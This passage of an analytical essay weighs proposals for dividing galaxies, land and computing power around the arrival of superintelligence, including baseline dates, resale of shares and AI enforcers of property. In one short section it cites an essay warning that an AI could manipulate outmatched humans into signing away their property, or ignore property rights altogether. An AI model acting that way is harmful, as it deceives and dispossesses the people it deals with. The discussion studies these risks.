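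Equal tickets avoid most disputes over old borders, because nobody has to prove what their ancestors owned. The baseline date matters only for deciding who is alive to be counted. Each ticket would also be enormous, since one commenter estimates that about 20 billion galaxies' worth of matter is within reach, or two and a half galaxies for each person now alive.

The portion for altruists needs a base period over which to measure people's generosity, just as a fishing quota needs one for measuring past catches. If that period is still to come, people may give more to improve their records. This is welcome if the judges can recognise real generosity, but wasteful if they count donations to a friend's foundation.

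### How tickets turn into present wealth

A reader of the epilogue objected that if people can sell their tickets for money or property on Earth, the rich will buy them, and the distribution of wealth around 2040 will permanently determine how the universe is divided. The size of this effect depends on how much people want space.

Suppose everyone spends the same fraction α of their total wealth, tickets included, on space. Let W be all the wealth on Earth and p the market value of all the tickets. Total spending on space must equal the value of the tickets, so

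p = α(W + p), which gives p = αW / (1 − α).

If one of n people has Earth wealth w, that person spends α(w + p/n) on space. Dividing by p gives the person's final share:

(1 − α) × w/W + α × 1/n.

The final share is a weighted average of the person's share of Earth's wealth and an equal share. If people care little about space, α is small and each person's final share is close to their share of wealth. If they care about space more than anything on Earth, α is close to 1 and most people keep most of their tickets.

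*If stars were given out today*, on a personal website, gives the richest 1.5 per cent's share of wealth as 47.5 per cent and the poorest 39.5 per cent's share as 0.5 per cent. If people divided the Milky Way's stars in proportion to wealth, the richest group would average 400 stars each and the poorest 0.16. Putting the same wealth figures into the formula gives the following shares after trading.

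| Fraction of wealth people spend on space | Richest 1.5% end up with | Poorest 39.5% end up with |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 4% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 90% | 6% | 36% |

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy out more than a small minority. This matches the case in the bottom row, where the tickets are worth nine times everything else people own. The objection to resale assumes a case closer to the top row, and it becomes stronger if poor people value space less than rich people do because they have more urgent uses for the money.

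The critic cites Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and many sold them cheaply. Many of the sellers needed cash because inflation had destroyed their savings. In Plan A everyone gets a public dividend, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $1.6 million a year by 2035, so few people would have to sell to pay the rent. But because nobody knows what a galaxy is worth, people might still sell for too little.

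Plan A therefore has a second baseline date, the day ticket resale opens. The headcount determines who gets a ticket, but final shares also depend on how wealth is distributed when resale opens. A waiting period would only postpone that date, and people could evade the wait by promising to sell later, unless the AI refused to enforce such promises.

### Why a permanent gap might matter

The critic argues that a person with a whole galaxy could still have grounds for complaint if others have far more. A bigger house soon stops adding much to anyone's life, but energy can keep a mind running, so a person with a thousand galaxies might live roughly a thousand times as long as a person with one. This assumes that people will want such long lives and that an extra billion years is worth about as much as the first billion. If the extra years are worth much less, the gap matters less.

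The stronger part of the objection is that the loss could be permanent. A family that sells its farm too cheaply today can hope that its grandchildren will earn enough to buy another, or vote for a tax on large estates. Once AI does all the work, people can no longer get richer by earning wages, and an enforcer that protects every completed sale might stop a later government from taxing the buyer's descendants. The family's later generations could then never recover from one bad sale in the 2040s.

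### Shares nobody can sell

The critic's first remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody may sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. Without resale, the division would depend only on the headcount and not on wealth on Earth.

An unsellable share protects its owner from a bad deal with an AI as well as from rich neighbours. *On owning galaxies* argues that even an AI that nominally respected property could get people to sign theirs away in some legally binding form, because humans would be hopelessly outmatched as traders. A ledger of voluntary transfers would record these deals as valid sales. A ban on sales would void them, but it wouldn't help against an AI that ignored property rights altogether, which the essay describes as more likely.

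If shares of space couldn't be sold, someone who would rather have a better life on Earth than a distant galaxy couldn't make that trade, and a buyer with plans for the galaxy couldn't have it. A compromise based on the jubilee could let an owner sell what a galaxy produced for a limited period, after which the galaxy would return to the owner's family.

The second remedy is to leave most of space unallocated at first. The critic would start by dividing everything within 1,000 light-years and assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, by some future contest or civic process. The first shell contains something like ten million stars, or about one for every 800 people now alive, while the whole Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars.

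Later rounds allow people to fix the rules, but they also give them time to prepare. Commenters pointed out that if a later round went by headcount, people could clone themselves, much as Chinese families brought weddings forward before a land count. The critic would treat a person and all their clones as one claimant. That seems workable for exact copies but harder to apply to ten thousand children whom a parent has raised to agree about everything. The winners of the first round would also enter the second with more money and machines, so the rules would need to offset that advantage.

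### Waiting before dividing

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, would postpone setting the starting shares. In *How to Make the Future Better*, he recommends delaying decisions about space and making any new global arrangements explicitly temporary. He fears that whoever first grabs unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent superiority.

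Waiting to divide the galaxies would put very few of them out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the part of the universe people could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million. The greater danger is that the parties' relative strength changes while they wait. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. A division negotiated at the end of that decade would probably differ greatly from one negotiated at the start.

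A temporary arrangement therefore needs a rule for what happens when it ends. If it expires without one, the parties negotiate from whatever they have built up by then, and the expiry date becomes the baseline. A no-effect clause like the one in the Antarctic Treaty would stop anything done while the arrangement is in force from supporting a claim. The clause would work better if the arrangement also limited what each party could build, because a country with nine times the industry has a stronger bargaining position even if its claims are no better.

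A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested expanding more gradually, with people's resources growing tenfold at a time and everyone reviewing what had gone wrong before allowing the next increase. The commenter counted about nine steps before people reached their shares of the Sun's energy. Mistakes would show up while everyone still lived close enough together to correct them.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) criticises the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would postpone irreversible choices while it worked out what is valuable. The paper argues that carrying out this idea risks being illiberal, even though it sounds liberal in the abstract. It defends markets and democracy instead, partly because democracies can correct errors and redistribute wealth peacefully. Taxes are therefore another way to repair a bad starting division, if the enforcer's code allows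 them. Forethought says only that its nightwatchman might collect taxes, and an AI told simply to protect property could treat a new tax as theft.

### Letting AIs compete for their owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also wants people to have time to think, but he doesn't rely on a freeze. In "Decoupling deliberation from competition" (2021), he worries that rivalry between people with powerful AIs will push them to hand over decisions too early and adopt whatever beliefs help them win. They could agree to stop competing, but they would have to halt economic growth as well as war, since growth can give one side an advantage later. He would prefer that AIs compete on people's behalf, keeping them safe and gathering resources for them to use however they like once they have made up their minds.

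This plan has something like a baseline date, even though no authority fixes anyone's holdings. In an earlier essay on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, Christiano explored the hope that a group could copy whatever strategy worked best for others, and so end up with about the same share of the future as it had of the world's resources. If so, people would keep roughly the shares they had when AIs started competing on their behalf. But the assumption could fail, for example because ruthless groups can extort cautious ones, and the outcome would then favour the ruthless.

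### Leaving nothing to fight over

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, stated a related aim, to avoid giving people a motive to fight over an AI's initial design. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. Programmers from rival countries could then write the same instructions, because the instructions wouldn't include any country's demands.

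If the AI acts on what people's improved selves would want, present holdings are irrelevant unless those selves would want to respect them, so seizing a valley gains nothing. This gives the weak a good reason to accept the design. A ruler who already controls a tenth of the world has less reason to, and would still have a motive to fight for a different AI, because this one would count the ruler as one person in eight billion. The factions would also have to trust that nobody had rigged the extrapolation.

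The idea came up again in the discussion of Plan A. The idea is much harder to explain than equal tickets, and one participant who wanted people to talk about it more admitted having no short explanation that an ordinary intelligent reader would recognise as fair.

### Which dates could people still change?

The proposals differ in the date they imply and in who could revise the shares afterwards.

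| Proposal | Date it implies | Who could revise the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's nightwatchman | The launch of the first probe able to win a race | Perhaps voters, who can change the code |
| AI Futures Project's tradable tickets | The headcount, then the opening of resale | Buyers and sellers, or the designers of later rounds |
| Inalienable shares | The headcount | Nobody, unless someone can change the ban |
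| MacAskill's temporary arrangements | None until they end | Whoever negotiates the next arrangement |
| Christiano's competing AIs | The start of the competition | Any rival whose AI does better |
| Yudkowsky's extrapolation | The day the AI settles whose wishes count | The AI, if people's improved selves would want it |

Even where voters can change the rules, the starting shares may decide the outcome. Suppose each person has one vote and each star can support the same number of people. A family with a thousand stars could eventually raise a thousand times as many voters as a family with one, and those voters might well oppose any redistribution. Forethought leaves open who should vote. Fixing each founding family's total number of votes at the start would prevent this, but individuals' votes would later carry very unequal weight.

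Distance also limits revision of the starting shares. If a court on Earth found that someone had obtained a galaxy two million light-years away by fraud, the nightwatchman there would keep protecting the fraudster for at least two million years, until the ruling arrived. Eventually the expansion of the universe would carry the most distant colonies to where no message could reach them. Forethought suggests the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted that far apart, but by then the rightful owner would have no way to reach the stolen galaxy.

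## Whether expecting such a freeze speeds up the race for land, space and compute

If nobody can take back a stolen galaxy, how much each party holds when the nightwatchman AIs begin protecting holdings matters a great deal. No government has announced a date for this protection to begin. But some people in the AI industry already talk as though wealth and power will stop changing hands soon after superintelligence arrives, and a few writers worry that this expectation could start a rush to grab more before then.

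The argument has four steps:

1. People expect the holdings of some coming moment to become permanent.
2. They believe this firmly enough to act on it.
3. They can buy or seize more in the time left.
4. The rush costs the world more than it gains.

The critic who objected to tradable tickets for galaxies compares the situation to a party game in which everyone keeps what they are holding when the music stops, so each player should grab as much as possible first. In practice that means taking reckless bets and fighting anything that might delay their gains, including safety measures. According to the critic, the supplement to *AI 2040* contains a similar warning that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the crucial period competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Another critic of the AI Futures Project's plan thinks the plan gives strength too much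 weight anyway, because a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide which ways of training AI are unsafe.

People don't have to be certain of a freeze to act on it. Let f be the chance that a freeze comes, h the chance that it protects the kind of thing you hold, and b the chance that its baseline date is still ahead. If protection would add G to the value of a holding, and getting the holding costs c more than it will earn in the ordinary way, a rush pays when

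f · h · b · G > c.

With f at 20 per cent and the other two at 50 per cent, the product is 5 per cent. A holding that would gain 100 from protection is then worth getting only if c is below 5. A war or a data centre with no customers would cost far more than that, but sending a form to a regulator costs far less. If expecting a freeze is having any effect yet, it should show up first in paper claims that cost little to make.

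### A savings race

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, worked out what such a belief would do to saving and interest rates. In his model, identical households earn wages and own capital. In some year that nobody can predict, transformative AI arrives. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year, and AI takes over all human work. Each household then gets a permanent share of the AI's labour, which depends on its wealth at that moment. A household with capital k, when everyone else has K, receives

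(k/K)^λ

times the average share. The number λ sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same. If it is 1, a household that is 10 per cent richer than the others gets 10 per cent more AI labour. With λ at 2 it gets 21 per cent more, and with λ at 4 it gets 46 per cent more.

The day the AI arrives is both the baseline date and the effective date, and it is hidden. Maresca doesn't say whether markets or politics would determine the shares, and his model contains no enforcer. It requires only that people expect the shares to last.

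Saving now earns a household the usual return, plus a chance of a bigger share later. In simplified form, one more unit of capital adds

p · (λ/k) · (value of all future AI wages),

where p is the chance that the AI arrives next year. Lending money to someone else doesn't earn this bonus, because only capital counts towards the share. Lenders therefore demand enough interest to make up for what they give up, and rates rise.

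Maresca took the arrival dates from two sets of forecasts, one by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the next few years. The table gives the interest rates in the model's first year.

| How households share the AI's labour | One-year rate (Cotra) | One-year rate (Metaculus) | Thirty-year rate (Cotra) | Thirty-year rate (Metaculus) |
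|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally (λ = 0) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| In proportion to wealth (λ = 1) | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| λ = 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| λ = 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the rise comes from letting wealth count at all. The top row would correspond to equal shares that nobody can sell. In that case there would be no race, and long-term rates would be high only because people expect fast growth.

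Everyone in the model saves more, so everyone ends up with the same share as before. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, since they would all be better off if they agreed to save less. Less is wasted than in a war, because the savings pay for machines and buildings. But households accumulate so much capital that it earns less in production, even while interest rates stay high.

The households in Maresca's model also start by saving about 80 per cent of the economy's output, which he admits is extreme. Without the competition, their saving would be negative at first, because they expect to be much richer later. He notes that real households differ in wealth and beliefs, and that his model fixes the total amount of AI labour. In reality people could build more of it, so one household could gain without another losing.

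Actual interest rates are nowhere near those in the lower rows. In 2025 ten-year US government bonds paid roughly 2 per cent a year above inflation, and American households saved around 5 per cent of their income after tax. Either most people don't expect transformative AI soon, or they don't expect their wealth on the day to determine their share. Maresca thinks the average household probably doesn't hold the forecasters' beliefs. The model predicts how people would act if they held both beliefs, but bond yields suggest that few do. This is less reassuring for chips and rockets than for savings, because a few dozen executives and officials decide most chip and rocket purchases.

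### If property doesn't survive

The first step of the argument fails if superintelligence makes today's property worthless. An essay mentioned earlier, which calls it absurd to plan for owning galaxies, predicts that it will. Property rights are entries in government databases, backed by force, and a superintelligence would be stronger than that force. A chief executive whose AI obeyed only him wouldn't resign just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but humans wouldn't be part of that agreement. Even an AI that cared about people would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

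A defender of the opposite view replied that AIs may well end up following their makers' written instructions, which tell them to serve users and obey national law. The new economy would then grow out of the old one, because the people in charge would be rich and happy with the present order, and nobody would have time to replace it. He offered this as one possibility among many. That seems fair, so the essay's doubts should reduce the expected reward for acquiring property early, but not to zero. If property has a 30 per cent chance of surviving, a freeze on property is worth at most 30 per cent of what it would be worth if survival were certain.

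Doubt about whether property rights will last may also only change what people grab. If they expect shares and title deeds to become worthless while power still matters, they have reason to seek control of the AI itself or the chips it runs on. One participant in the debate thought a small committee overseeing the AI would replace shareholders as the ruling class, much as industrialists replaced landed aristocrats. Anyone who expected this would lobby for a seat on the committee instead of buying stock.

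Expecting a heavy tax is a better reason not to grab. Another commenter thought that voters would become much more willing to redistribute wealth once AI did all the work, because nobody could then defend a fortune as a reward for effort or hope to earn one. A tax on all large holdings would make any kind of late grab less valuable, unless the enforcer treated new taxes as theft and blocked them.

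### Would a trusted enforcer calm people down?

There would be a rush even without an AI to enforce a freeze, partly because some grabbing is defensive. A government may seize a strip of hills because it fears what its neighbour would do from them. Forethought similarly argues that if people may use whatever resources they can take and defend in space, they have a reason to race for them, even if they use up much of them on the way.

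Suppose that holding the hills gives a government security worth B a year. At 5 per cent interest, permanent security is worth 20B. If an AI will make invasion impossible in three years, the hills provide security only until then, which is worth about 2.7B. Expecting the AI to enforce the freeze therefore removes nearly seven-eighths of the defensive reason to take the hills. But if they also contain a copper mine, the same expectation makes the mine's income safer for whoever holds it on the baseline date. Whether the freeze makes governments less or more likely to seize the hills depends on whether the defensive or the economic motive is stronger, and on whether they trust the AI to enforce it.

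*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* relies on the calming effect. Its author wants the leading powers to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that keeps the peace between states, perhaps as the centre of a treaty between the United States and China. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the ASI would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed and, if necessary, destroy the weapons without hurting anybody. Because the powers could check how the ASI was trained, they would have less to fear from coming second and less reason to start a desperate war while they still could.

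Some details of the proposal would work against this. Its author suggests that where the rules are ambiguous, the AI might work out a fair bargain between the world powers "in proportion to how much power they have". Changing the AI's duties would take a consensus of the major powers. Both rules give a country a reason to gain power before the AI starts work. The author also concedes that China might demand an exemption for an invasion of Taiwan. Once one exemption is under discussion, other governments might build up forces near places they want so they can ask for their own.

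The proposal guards better against a rush for space. The AI would stop any country from sending out probes to settle a large claim too early. The author compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 that gave the other major powers all of Canada and England the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Those powers wouldn't have known how much they were giving away, and they had no right to speak for people not yet born. A commenter noted that when war is no longer possible, countries need some other fallback if negotiations fail. On Earth, they could keep the property they now hold, but there is no obvious equivalent for resources nobody owns.

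Rivals could also agree on shares before they know who will win. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) compares such deals to insurance, which you can buy only before lightning strikes your house. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) A government might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but a government that has already won has no reason to share. An early deal would also leave nothing to rush for, unless the negotiators based the shares on each side's strength when they signed.

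### Satellites by the hundred thousand

In the last week of December 2025, China filed plans for about 203,000 satellites with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that registers satellites' orbits and radio frequencies. The two largest networks would have 96,714 satellites each, according to Seibo's *China outlines mega constellations in ITU satellite filings* (2026). Grey's *The 200,000-Satellite Filing* (2026) argues that the filing is too large to be a near-term deployment plan. By June the figure was 244,000, according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026), which reports that between 1,300 and 1,900 Chinese-made satellites were in orbit.

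A rush before a freeze should produce cheap claims that exist on paper and go far beyond what the claimant can use soon. The International Telecommunication Union has long worried about claims like this, called "paper satellites", which operators register just to secure the frequencies.

But the ITU's own rules are enough to explain the filings. An operator that files later generally has to avoid interfering with one that filed earlier, so operators have a reason to file early even if no one ever builds a superintelligence. SatNews (2026) notes that a country also risks losing its rights unless a percentage of its satellites are working by set deadlines. Someone who expects a freeze in the early 2030s could still hope that it comes before those deadlines, but the filings can be explained without that.

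The American case points even more clearly to ordinary motives. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed SpaceX, which now has just over 11,000 satellites in orbit, to launch up to a million more to serve as data centres there. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If SpaceX only just met the 2035 and 2038 deadlines, it would have to launch about 365 satellites a day between them. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others want.

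The licence gives SpaceX only a weak claim to anything. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that SpaceX can use its radio frequencies only for backup and emergencies, and can't demand protection from other operators' interference. A company that wanted a holding for an AI to protect would have wanted a stronger claim. There are plainer reasons to put computers in orbit, where satellites can get nearly continuous sunlight. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, describes the plan as a way round the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the decision would help to power "America's leadership and growth", according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026).

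SpaceX could still gain near-permanent control of the best sunlit orbits by filling them with satellites, since others would have to stay clear of the satellites whatever the licence provides. In a Forethought podcast, two researchers discuss how SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock its rivals out of space. That would be a kind of freeze, but the leading country would impose it by force.

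### Keep-out zones on the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory on the Moon. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and its partners adopted in 2020, let signatories announce "safety zones" around their bases, where others should coordinate with them before working. Only a few ridges near the Moon's south pole get almost constant sunlight, and some of the craters beside them hold ice. The zones should end when the work does, but a base that stays in operation could keep others off such a ridge for decades.

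In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, told the agency to have a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030. He warned in his directive that the first country to put one there might declare a keep-out zone that hampered American plans. This is the clearest recent case of an official giving fear of exclusion as a reason to hurry, but his concern was China, working with Russia, and had nothing to do with an enforcing AI. A trusted enforcer could calm this kind of race by announcing that keep-out zones won't count towards anyone's share.

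Growth alone could eventually make it worth hurrying. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list races to grab resources beyond Earth among the main challenges advanced AI would bring, and recommend starting now on a legal framework for such claims. They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. That makes the third step of the argument more plausible, because a party could take far more in the last year before a freeze than it could today.

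In one rough model, machines mine asteroids, build solar collectors and use the power to mine more. After four years the collectors cover about 80 times their original area, so a rival who starts then has to spend $40 billion to match an original investment of $500 million. Commenters doubted that a capable rival would wait four years, or that anybody could hide such a project. If the model is even roughly right, though, a small lead in space could become permanent without an enforcer to protect it.

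### Chips that wear out

Computers are a poor thing to hoard before a freeze, so heavy spending on them is weaker evidence of a rush than it first appears. *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* (格隆, 2026), a Chinese commentary, puts the big cloud companies' spending on computing capacity at more than $320 billion. Suppose the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. Then a dollar spent in 2026 buys an eighth of what a dollar buys in 2032, and by then the older chips may have failed. Someone who expected a freeze in 2032 would do better to buy chips in 2031 and, in the meantime, secure things that last, such as land with a good grid connection.

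Companies are buying chips to serve customers they have now or hope to have soon. Governments have their own reasons. The Express Tribune's *The race to rule AI* quotes the American AI Action Plan of 2025 on the "broad economic and military benefits" of having the largest AI ecosystem. These motives would drive the race even if everyone knew no freeze was coming, so a small chance of one probably speeds it up only a little.

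Fear of falling behind for good is harder to classify. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI balance of power*, middle powers may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and building them still takes enormous amounts of money and energy. A government that believes this expects today's shares of computing power to last, as in the first step of the argument. But its reason is that a lead in AI would keep growing, so it would hurry even if nobody had proposed an AI that guards holdings.

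There is less evidence that expecting a freeze speeds up the race for land than for space or compute. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and Donald Trump was already talking about acquiring Greenland in 2019. Russia has cited security and history, and the United States has cited security and resources, all reasons that would have been familiar a century ago.

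### The permanent underclass

The belief is easiest to find in conversation. 格隆 describes a guest essay in the *New York Times* by Jasmine Sun, who interviewed engineers, researchers and founders in Silicon Valley. They were much more pessimistic about AI and jobs in private than when she was recording. Many used the phrase "permanent underclass", which Americans coined in the 1960s for factory workers left behind by automation. It now means everyone who isn't rich when AI replaces human labour, and who will live on welfare from then on while the rich use superintelligences to earn money.

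This is the first step of the argument almost word for word. The critic of tradable tickets thinks that the jokes about escaping the underclass show people already behaving as the argument predicts. That may be true of some people, but a programmer who expects to lose her job would save hard and look for a better-paid one even if moving between classes stayed as easy as it has been. Talk is also weak evidence of behaviour, and founders of AI companies have usually wanted to get rich anyway.

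Someone who fears unemployment can relax once they have enough to live on, but someone who expects a permanent ranking never has enough, because what matters is having more than other people. If engineers with $20 million in the bank kept taking bigger risks and said the coming freeze was the reason, that would be better evidence of the second motive than jokes are.

The Chinese commentary also questions whether the winners will keep their places. It cites the British Isles, where about 7,000 families of gentry and nobles owned some 80 per cent of the land in 1873. Falling farm rents and death duties broke up many of the great estates within two generations, without anyone having to seize the land, though the families' position must have looked permanent. An AI that merely protected property and recorded voluntary sales would have let most of this happen, so even a successful grabber might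 not keep the gains for as long as they hoped.

### What would tell the two explanations apart

Prices could help show whether expecting a freeze is speeding up the race. The amount of buying can't show this, because profit and fear would also produce more satellites and data centres. A freeze adds the most value to holdings that the owner might otherwise lose. Suppose two farms each earn 10 a year and the interest rate is 5 per cent. One is safe and worth 200. The other is near a disputed border, and its owner has a 5 per cent chance of losing it each year, so it is worth 100. If buyers come to think there is a one-in-four chance that an AI will soon start protecting whoever holds the land, the second farm's value rises to 125 and the first stays at 200. If AI is instead making farming more profitable, both farms rise in value by the same proportion.

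A peace deal would also narrow the gap between them, so a narrower gap at one border would be weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if prices rose near many unrelated disputed borders in the same month, after news of plans for an AI enforcer and without diplomatic progress.

The best way to test whether expecting a freeze speeds up the race would be to announce a cutoff date that has already passed. Suppose the United States and China credibly announced that a future AI would protect only what each party had held at the end of the previous year. Companies that wanted satellites to serve customers would keep filing for orbits and ordering rockets, but anyone filing in the hope of a permanent claim would have no reason to file again. If new filings fell sharply while rocket orders held steady, the expectation of a freeze had been driving the filings.

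## Choosing a date in one worked case

A cutoff at the end of last year is useful only if someone can find out who held what on that day, and much of the world's land has no written record of this.

### Land without papers

*The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), a report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and its partners ILC and CIRAD, finds that official registries and land surveys cover only 35 per cent of the world's land, recording who owns or may use it. Another 55 per cent has no such record, and the status of the remaining 10 per cent is unclear. A lot of wealth depends on these records. In *Informal land ownership a major issue globally, highlights World Bank*, Campbell (2026) quotes the bank's head of land work as saying that land and buildings make up two-thirds of the world's assets, worth about $415 trillion.

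Land usually has holders even when no document names them. In sub-Saharan Africa, 73 per cent of the land is under customary tenure, where communities decide by their own rules who farms what. Governments recognise only 1 per cent as customary land, and most of the rest officially belongs to the state. An AI that took its baseline map from the registries would therefore protect the state's claims against those of the people who live on the land.

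Neighbours often know whose field is whose, and FAO, ILC and CIRAD note that many people in the region feel fairly secure without documents. The AI could ask them, but only after the announcement, when a false answer might gain someone a farm. Older maps would help a little. According to FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026), maps cover about 77 per cent of reported customary land, though often only roughly. Satellites have photographed the land since 1972, but the photographs show fields, not who farmed them.

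### How many borders are in dispute?

The number of territorial disputes depends on what you count. Hensel, in *The ICOW Territorial Claims Data Set*, counts pairs of states whose officials have explicitly claimed the same territory. His provisional data have 837 such claims between 1816 and 2001 and list 109 as ongoing, about half of them in Asia and Oceania. Wood (2019), in *A Primer on Boundary Disputes*, describes a database of about 200 disputed or contentious places, including breakaway regions such as Somaliland and vaguer quarrels such as Afghanistan's with Pakistan. Afghanistan rejects the border that British India imposed in 1893 but hasn't proposed another line, so an AI would have only Pakistan's map to look at.

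O'Brien (2023), in *The Oil Blessing?*, counted 336 potential maritime boundaries as of 2016. Neighbours had yet to agree on all or part of 205 of them (61 per cent), but they were actively claiming the same water in only 49 of those cases. A freeze with a late date could start disputes over the other 156, because a state that had never needed a line would have a reason to publish one that favoured itself.

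Papanicolopulu (2024), in *Maritime Boundaries after Delimitation*, points out that states sometimes refuse to accept a boundary even after judges have ruled or negotiators have signed. On land, Croatia and Slovenia still contest a 1.7-acre plot because Croatia doesn't recognise the 2017 arbitration award.

The choice of date sometimes decides a dispute. Nepal claims 372 square kilometres on its border with India under an 1816 treaty. India has occupied the area since its 1962 war with China, according to Buddhi Narayan Shrestha, a former head of Nepal's survey department, in *Borderlines* (2025), the newsletter of IBRU, a border research centre at Durham University. If he is right, the land goes to Nepal under a 1960 baseline but to India under a 1970 one.

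### Finding the chips

Computing chips should be easier, since only a few companies make the advanced ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and inspectors could trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and TSMC, which makes them.

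That figure is an estimate of what two cooperating governments could find, and nobody can trace chips that well today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. The sellers' records for those chips presumably name the wrong customer, so a search that relied on sales records alone would miss a lot of chips. The 98.5 per cent figure could still be right, because China's government could probably find most of the smuggled chips if it agreed to look.

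Finding a chip also doesn't establish whose holding it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. If the AI protected only owners, a laboratory that rented its computers could lose them when the lease ran out.

### Two parties and 200 units

Now assume perfect records, so that only the choice of rule matters. Two parties, A and B, live in a region of 200 equal units of land. In year 0, A holds 60 units, B holds 40, and nobody has claimed the other 100. In year 5, A seizes 10 from B. In year 10, the builders of an AI announce a freeze that will take effect in year 12.

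A unit is worth 1 to a party that keeps it forever, and taking one costs 0.6. For simplicity, we ignore any income earned in the meantime and assume that by year 10 both parties guard what they have, so only the unclaimed land can be grabbed. Grabbing a unit is then worthwhile if the grabber expects to get more than 60 per cent of its permanent value.

| Rule | Who holds what when the freeze binds | Expected share of a unit's value from a year-10 grab | Does the grab pay? |
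|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline at year 12 | A 120, B 80, if they split the unclaimed land evenly | 100% | Yes |
| Baseline at year 10, just before the announcement | A 70, B 30, 100 unclaimed | 0% | No |
| Baseline at year 0 | A 60, B 40, 100 unclaimed | 0% | No |
| Title after twelve years' possession | A 70, B 30, with A's seizure and any new grabs open to challenge | 28% if others are alert, 78% if they aren't | Only if others are inattentive |
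| Hidden date, drawn from years 0 to 12 | A 70, B 30 with a 58% chance, otherwise A 60, B 40; 100 unclaimed | 17% | No |
| Baseline at year 12, with a reset fifty years later | As in the top row if the grab pays | 91% discounting at 5% a year, 39% at 1% | Only at 5% |

With the baseline at year 12, A and B take all 100 unclaimed units and use up 60 of them in the process. A race to claim the units first could use up the remaining 40 as well.

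Even so, both parties might vote for year 12. If they split the land evenly and spend only the 60, A ends up with 120 units after spending 30, for a net of 90, and B nets 50. With the baseline at year 0, A has 60 and B has 40, so B, whose land was seized, does better by joining the rush than by getting that land back.

This is because the two safe baselines leave half the region idle, and 100 unused units are a bigger loss than the 60 spent on a rush. The AI can fix this by handing out the unclaimed land later, under a rule that ignores who occupies it. Where much land is still unclaimed, that rule matters more than the choice of date. If the AI gave each party 50 units on top of its year-0 holdings, A would have 110 and B 90, and neither would have spent anything on a rush.

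### How far to trust the table

Year 0 looks like the fairest baseline partly because the case starts there. If B had stolen 20 units from A three years earlier, a baseline at year 0 would protect that theft. By year 12, families may also have lived on the 10 seized units for seven years.

The year-10 baseline works only if the announcement surprises everybody. If A hears about it in year 9, A can claim unclaimed land that year and keep it. Moving the baseline back to year 8 would prevent this and wouldn't change anything else in the example.

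Under the possession rule, A's old seizure has already lasted five years by the announcement. If those years count, the seizure has a 48 per cent chance of surviving the remaining seven when B is alert, and 87 per cent when B isn't. For the unclaimed land, the table's figures are probably too low, because they assume that somebody is entitled to object. If nobody is, a grab is almost certain to succeed, and the possession rule is as bad as a baseline at year 12.

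The hidden date deters a grab in year 10, but a grab in year 4 would have a 67 per cent chance of counting, which is just enough to make it worthwhile for anyone who expected the draw. The hidden date also leaves to chance whether B gets its 10 units of land back. Even a draw from years 0 to 10, which would make no new grab worthwhile, would give B only an even chance of recovering them.

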